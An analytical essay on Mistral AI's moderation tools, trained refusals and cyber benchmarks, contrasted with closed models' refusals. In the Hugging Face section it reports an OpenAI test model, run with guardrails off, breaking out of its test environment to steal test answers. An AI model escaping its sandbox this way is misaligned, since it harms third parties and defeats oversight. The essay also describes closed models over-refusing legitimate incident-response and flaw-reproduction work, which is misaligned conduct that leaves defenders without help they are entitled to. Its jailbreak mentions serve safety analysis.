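According to Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, deployers must host Shieldstral themselves. One graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory is enough, but a small company still has to install the classifier, write the questions and choose the thresholds.

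### The AILuminate comparison

MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, has come closest to testing whether outside guardrails can make a permissive model safe. In the English results of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it graded both Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B 24.10 Fair on their own and Good with output moderation, a filter on their answers.

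The benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified advice. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 unpublished prompts per language. A group of language models judges the answers. Most grades compare a system's share of violating answers with that of a reference system (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons derives the reference from the two best-scoring open-weights models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

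| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

The result supports Mensch's view, because a filter brought both models up to the grade of OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining. But the grades do not show how much the filter helped, because a fall from 2.9 to 0.6 times the reference and a fall from 1.6 to 1.4 times would both move a model from Fair to Good. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that errors by the judging models can make a system's margin of error span several grades.

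Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weights model, earned Very Good in the same English results. MLCommons classes it as a "bare model", with no outside filter. The filtered Mistral models therefore did worse than a model that relied on its own training. The order was reversed in French, where MLCommons graded Mistral Large with output moderation Very Good and Gemma Good. The French results include no unfiltered Mistral model, so they do not show what the filter contributed.

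Even the English comparison may be confounded, because MLCommons tested the unfiltered Mistral models through an API, and Ghosh and colleagues note that a provider can add safeguards there. An earlier model, Mistral Large 2402, also received a Very Good rating, but MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* does not state which safeguards were running.

AILuminate counts only violating answers, so a system that refused everything would be graded Excellent. The improvement from Fair to Good could therefore have come with many more needless refusals. The test also uses single prompts and leaves out expert attackers. The English grades were online by December 2024, and Mistral has since released newer models, so those grades are weak evidence about its current models.

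Mistral's recommended guardrails check only inputs, whereas the setup that MLCommons rated "Good" filtered outputs. A deployer who wants to reproduce that setup has to add a separate output filter.

### Whether deployers switch the tools on

These tools work only if the deployer adds the system prompt, declares the moderation rules or runs the classifier. How many deployers do so appears to be unknown. Mistral AI gives no usage figures in its documentation, and Vidgen and colleagues write only that "many developers" use such guardrails. Mistral could count the customers of its own API who use its moderation rules, because each rule is part of a request or an agent's settings. It has no comparable record of what people do with downloaded weights.

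The little available evidence concerns default settings. Vidgen and colleagues noted in 2023 that most models came with no system prompt by default. Meta originally supplied a safety prompt with Llama 2 but withdrew it after Röttger and colleagues and others criticised the model's over-refusal. Deployers have the same reason to leave a guardrail off, because they hear from customers whose harmless questions go unanswered but may never learn of a harmful answer. A customer who used Mistral Large through the API in late 2024 without adding a guardrail got the version that MLCommons graded Fair.

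## Refusals trained into Mistral's later models

A deployer who adds no guardrail still gets whatever refusals the model learned in training. Developers teach refusals in two main ways. They can include them among the sample answers used to train the instruct model. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the grader rewards refusing to write ransomware and penalises refusing to explain how ransomware spreads, the model gradually learns to treat the two requests differently.

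Both methods give the model a tendency learned from examples rather than a fixed rule, so it can misjudge a request unlike any of those examples. The model maker chooses the examples and the grader, and every deployer gets the resulting behavior by default.

### Version 0.2 of the 7B model

Mistral released version 0.2 of its 7B instruct model in December 2023, less than three months after the first version. Users reported that it declined requests the first version had answered.

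Such reports are weak evidence of how much the model changed. 404 Media had found that the first version already refused some requests erratically, so someone who tried a few questions on each version might have seen a difference by chance. A fair comparison would run the same few hundred prompts on both versions.

The reports also do not show that Mistral meant to add refusals, since the model could have learned them by accident from its tuning data.

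The longer trend toward refusal is much clearer. Mistral's first instruct model fully answered most of Röttger's unsafe questions, but by May 2026 its newer models refused nearly all plainly worded forbidden prompts. These results come from different tests, but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

### The preview of Mistral Large 4

On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, nicknamed Le Chonk. For the first three weeks people could use it only through Mistral's servers. Mistral announced that during this period selected cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Everyone else got the moderated version. The phrase "the same model" suggests that at least part of the moderation was outside the weights,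 where Mistral could relax it for some customers and keep it for others.

In the same announcement, Mistral argued against refusals by providers. Defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and closed models' safety filters can block that work, while attackers increasingly jailbreak the same models. Refusals can therefore hinder defenders who follow a provider's rules more than attackers who ignore them. Mistral instead offered the customer control it had promised in 2023, with organisations running the model on their own machines "under their own policies".

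The company added that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a security risk. Some customers had recently lost access, though not because of refusals. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that in June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

The preview is in some tension with the argument, because for those three weeks Mistral itself moderated a cyber-capable model and decided who could be trusted with less moderation. Mistral could answer that the arrangement was temporary, since it had promised to release the weights by the end of the month.

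### The test that leading closed models refused

Mistral's main evidence was a score of 82% on the CyberGym-E2E-AA test, the highest of any model. Two of the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task.

The test belongs to the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched in September. It has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project written in C or C++. The model receives the source code and must do three things:

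1. find a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch;
2. reproduce the flaw, for instance by producing an input that crashes the program;
3. patch the code.

Reproducing a flaw is a dual-use request. Defenders need the crash to confirm that the flaw exists and that the patch removes it, but attackers can use the same crash as the starting point for an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Artificial Analysis does not ask any model to build a working exploit, so the closed models were refusing one of the milder tasks that attackers need done. This supports Mistral's complaint that closed models' refusals are too broad.

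The 82% is much weaker evidence that Large 4 is the most skilled model, because a refusal counts as a failure and the ranking therefore mixes a model's ability with how often it refuses. The preview ranked only 64th of 225 models on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026). *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) also identifies a cyber test as the model's best result. Large 4 may have a real speciality in this area, but it also faced fewer competitors that would attempt the task. Mistral partly acknowledged this when it wrote that the score "reflects a practical advantage", since even a highly capable model is no use to a security team if it refuses the job.

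### Hugging Face's blocked defence

The best-documented case of such an obstruction comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on a company machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

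Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

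Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but Nolan identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that OpenAI admitted five days after the disclosure that the attacking agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails turned off. The model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

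The episode confirms that guardrails can stop legitimate defence during a real attack, but it gives Mistral's position limited support. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models quickly, so the blocks did it little harm, though a smaller victim might have had nothing to switch to. The company's account also refers to providers' guardrails in general. If a filter in front of the model did the blocking, the same model might have helped without it, and the episode would be evidence against a badly tuned filter more than against trained refusals.

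Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Why closed laboratories refuse, and whom they exempt

The case for refusing is that the strongest models can help an attacker far more than weaker ones can, so their refusals withhold more. Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn 898 real, reported software flaws into working exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, while most of the other systems succeeded on fewer than 15. The provider also cannot see who is asking, and the log that Hugging Face submitted would have looked much the same coming from an attacker who wanted help improving the agent.

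One alternative is to vet the customer instead of the request. Anthropic has a verification programme for security work, but PromptArmor, a security vendor, points out that it covers the Opus and Sonnet models and not the newer Fable 5. PromptArmor adds that security teams have reported blocks even on models whose guardrails Anthropic describes as relaxed. Anthropic also requires that Fable 5 conversations be logged and that its staff be allowed to review them. Many organisations could not accept that condition however well the guardrails worked, because an incident log may contain passwords and customer data.

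A provider that relaxes its refusals for a customer needs some way to notice if the customer was lying or if someone has stolen the account. Logging provides one, so although it puts defenders off, it is part of what makes it reasonable to trust them with more.

According to a Russian security news report, *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), Mistral is preparing a separate variant of Large 4 for vetted corporate partners. They may use it for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and for imitating an adversary's methods, but only on their own systems or those whose owners have expressly agreed. Mistral selects the users and sets the terms for this variant, whereas in 2023 Mensch had assigned decisions about acceptable use to whoever builds the application.

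### The 96.6% refusal rate

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The company's 2023 announcement of its first model had not mentioned refusals, but this time it advertised them, reporting that Large 4 declined 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, "the highest we measure among open models".

The refusal rate is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, the last of which contains harmful tasks for agents that can use tools. The table also gives scores on the Cyber Index, which averages CyberGym-E2E-AA and two other tests of finding and fixing flaws. All the figures come from Mistral's announcement except the preview's Cyber Index score, which 商傳媒 reported.

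| Open-weights model | Malicious cyber requests refused | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | not given |

Mistral's lead over Kimi K3 is less than three points, which could be chance if the test sets contain few cyber prompts. The difference from DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be chance. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular", but in the company's own chart, two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, score higher on the Cyber Index, at 57% and 56%.

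Mistral promoted October's preview for its willingness and the release for its refusals. These are compatible because they concern different requests. In the Cyber Index, models receive source code and must find and repair a flaw. The refusal tests use openly malicious requests, such as one for software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A model can learn to tell these apart by their wording and context. In the table, the models that refused more malicious requests did no worse at defensive work, which fits this explanation. A model maker can evidently have both, at least when the requests are as easy to tell apart as these.

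Some requests fall between them, with innocent wording but a harmful purpose. For example, an attacker who knows that a hospital runs an outdated copy of an open-source program could give Large 4 the program's source code and ask it to find and reproduce a flaw, exactly as a defender would. A model that does well on CyberGym-E2E-AA will probably comply. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem with phishing, where the harm depends on facts the model never sees. Such compliance counts as success in Mistral's 82% figure, and these requests are not included in its 96.6% figure.

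Antipov reports that Mistral noticed Large 4 could potentially help with real attacks, but found while monitoring requests that the model refused to attack live targets. Whether a target is live is a more practical dividing line than intent, because an agent can often tell whether it is working on a copy of some source code or on a running server. But a model that refuses all attacks on live targets also refuses penetration testers who have the owner's permission. That would explain why Mistral needs a separate variant for testers, and it means that the company's own refusals block some legitimate work, which is a problem it criticises in closed models.

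Neither AILuminate nor the refusal rate counts unnecessary refusals. Mistral states that Large 4 handles defensive tasks "without unnecessary refusals", and its 51% score on the Cyber Index is some evidence for this, but the score does not show how many failures were refusals. The three prompt sets are also public, so any model maker can train on them or on similar prompts, and the resulting score would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar requests.

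### An index that counts both kinds of error

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that avoids some of these weaknesses. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold when a user tries common techniques for getting around them (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

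The weighting matters when two models make opposite errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that refusals count twice as much:

- Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, so it scores (2 × 95 + 70) / 3 = 86.7.
- Model B refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, so it scores (2 × 70 + 95) / 3 = 78.3.

An unweighted mean would give both models 82.5, though someone who runs a security team might still prefer model B. Artificial Analysis defends the extra weight on the grounds that the index covers harms that are nearly universally condemned and have no legitimate use, including child abuse, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. The index leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as political bias. It can therefore show whether a model refuses what almost everyone agrees it should, but it cannot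 settle the dispute over dual-use requests.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open models locally, without a moderation classifier. This is meant to imitate someone determined to misuse the model, who cannot switch off the filters on OpenAI's servers but would run an open model without any. Mistral's moderation service and Shieldstral therefore don't improve its models' scores, even if they are useful to a bank or a school. Only trained refusals count for an open model in these tests, which gives Mistral a commercial reason to train them, whatever it believes about who should set the limits.

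### Refusals in a file that anyone can alter

Even this test uses the model as its maker released it, and people who have the weights can remove trained refusals. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes that makers permanently lose control over weights they release. Antipov reports that Mistral will keep improving Large 4's restrictions, but the improvements will reach only Mistral's own servers and people who download a newer version.

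The 96.6% figure therefore applies only to the unaltered model. Trained refusals offer some protection against impulsive or unskilled users, and in applications where the deployer has added no guardrail. They offer little against a competent group that plans an attack over weeks, the kind of user people worry about most when a model has strong hacking skills. Defenders can also remove refusals that obstruct them, so the same refusals hinder legitimate work less in an open model than in a closed one.

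The size of Large 4 makes its refusals somewhat more durable in practice. Even at one byte per weight, the model takes up about a terabyte, roughly 70 times as much as the file Mistral posted in 2023. Running it requires powerful servers, so most people will have to use it through a hosting company, which decides whether to run the original or an altered version. Antipov notes that companies selling access to the model need a separate licence from Mistral. Mistral could use that licence to require hosts to leave the refusals in place, a form of control it gave up with Mistral 7B.
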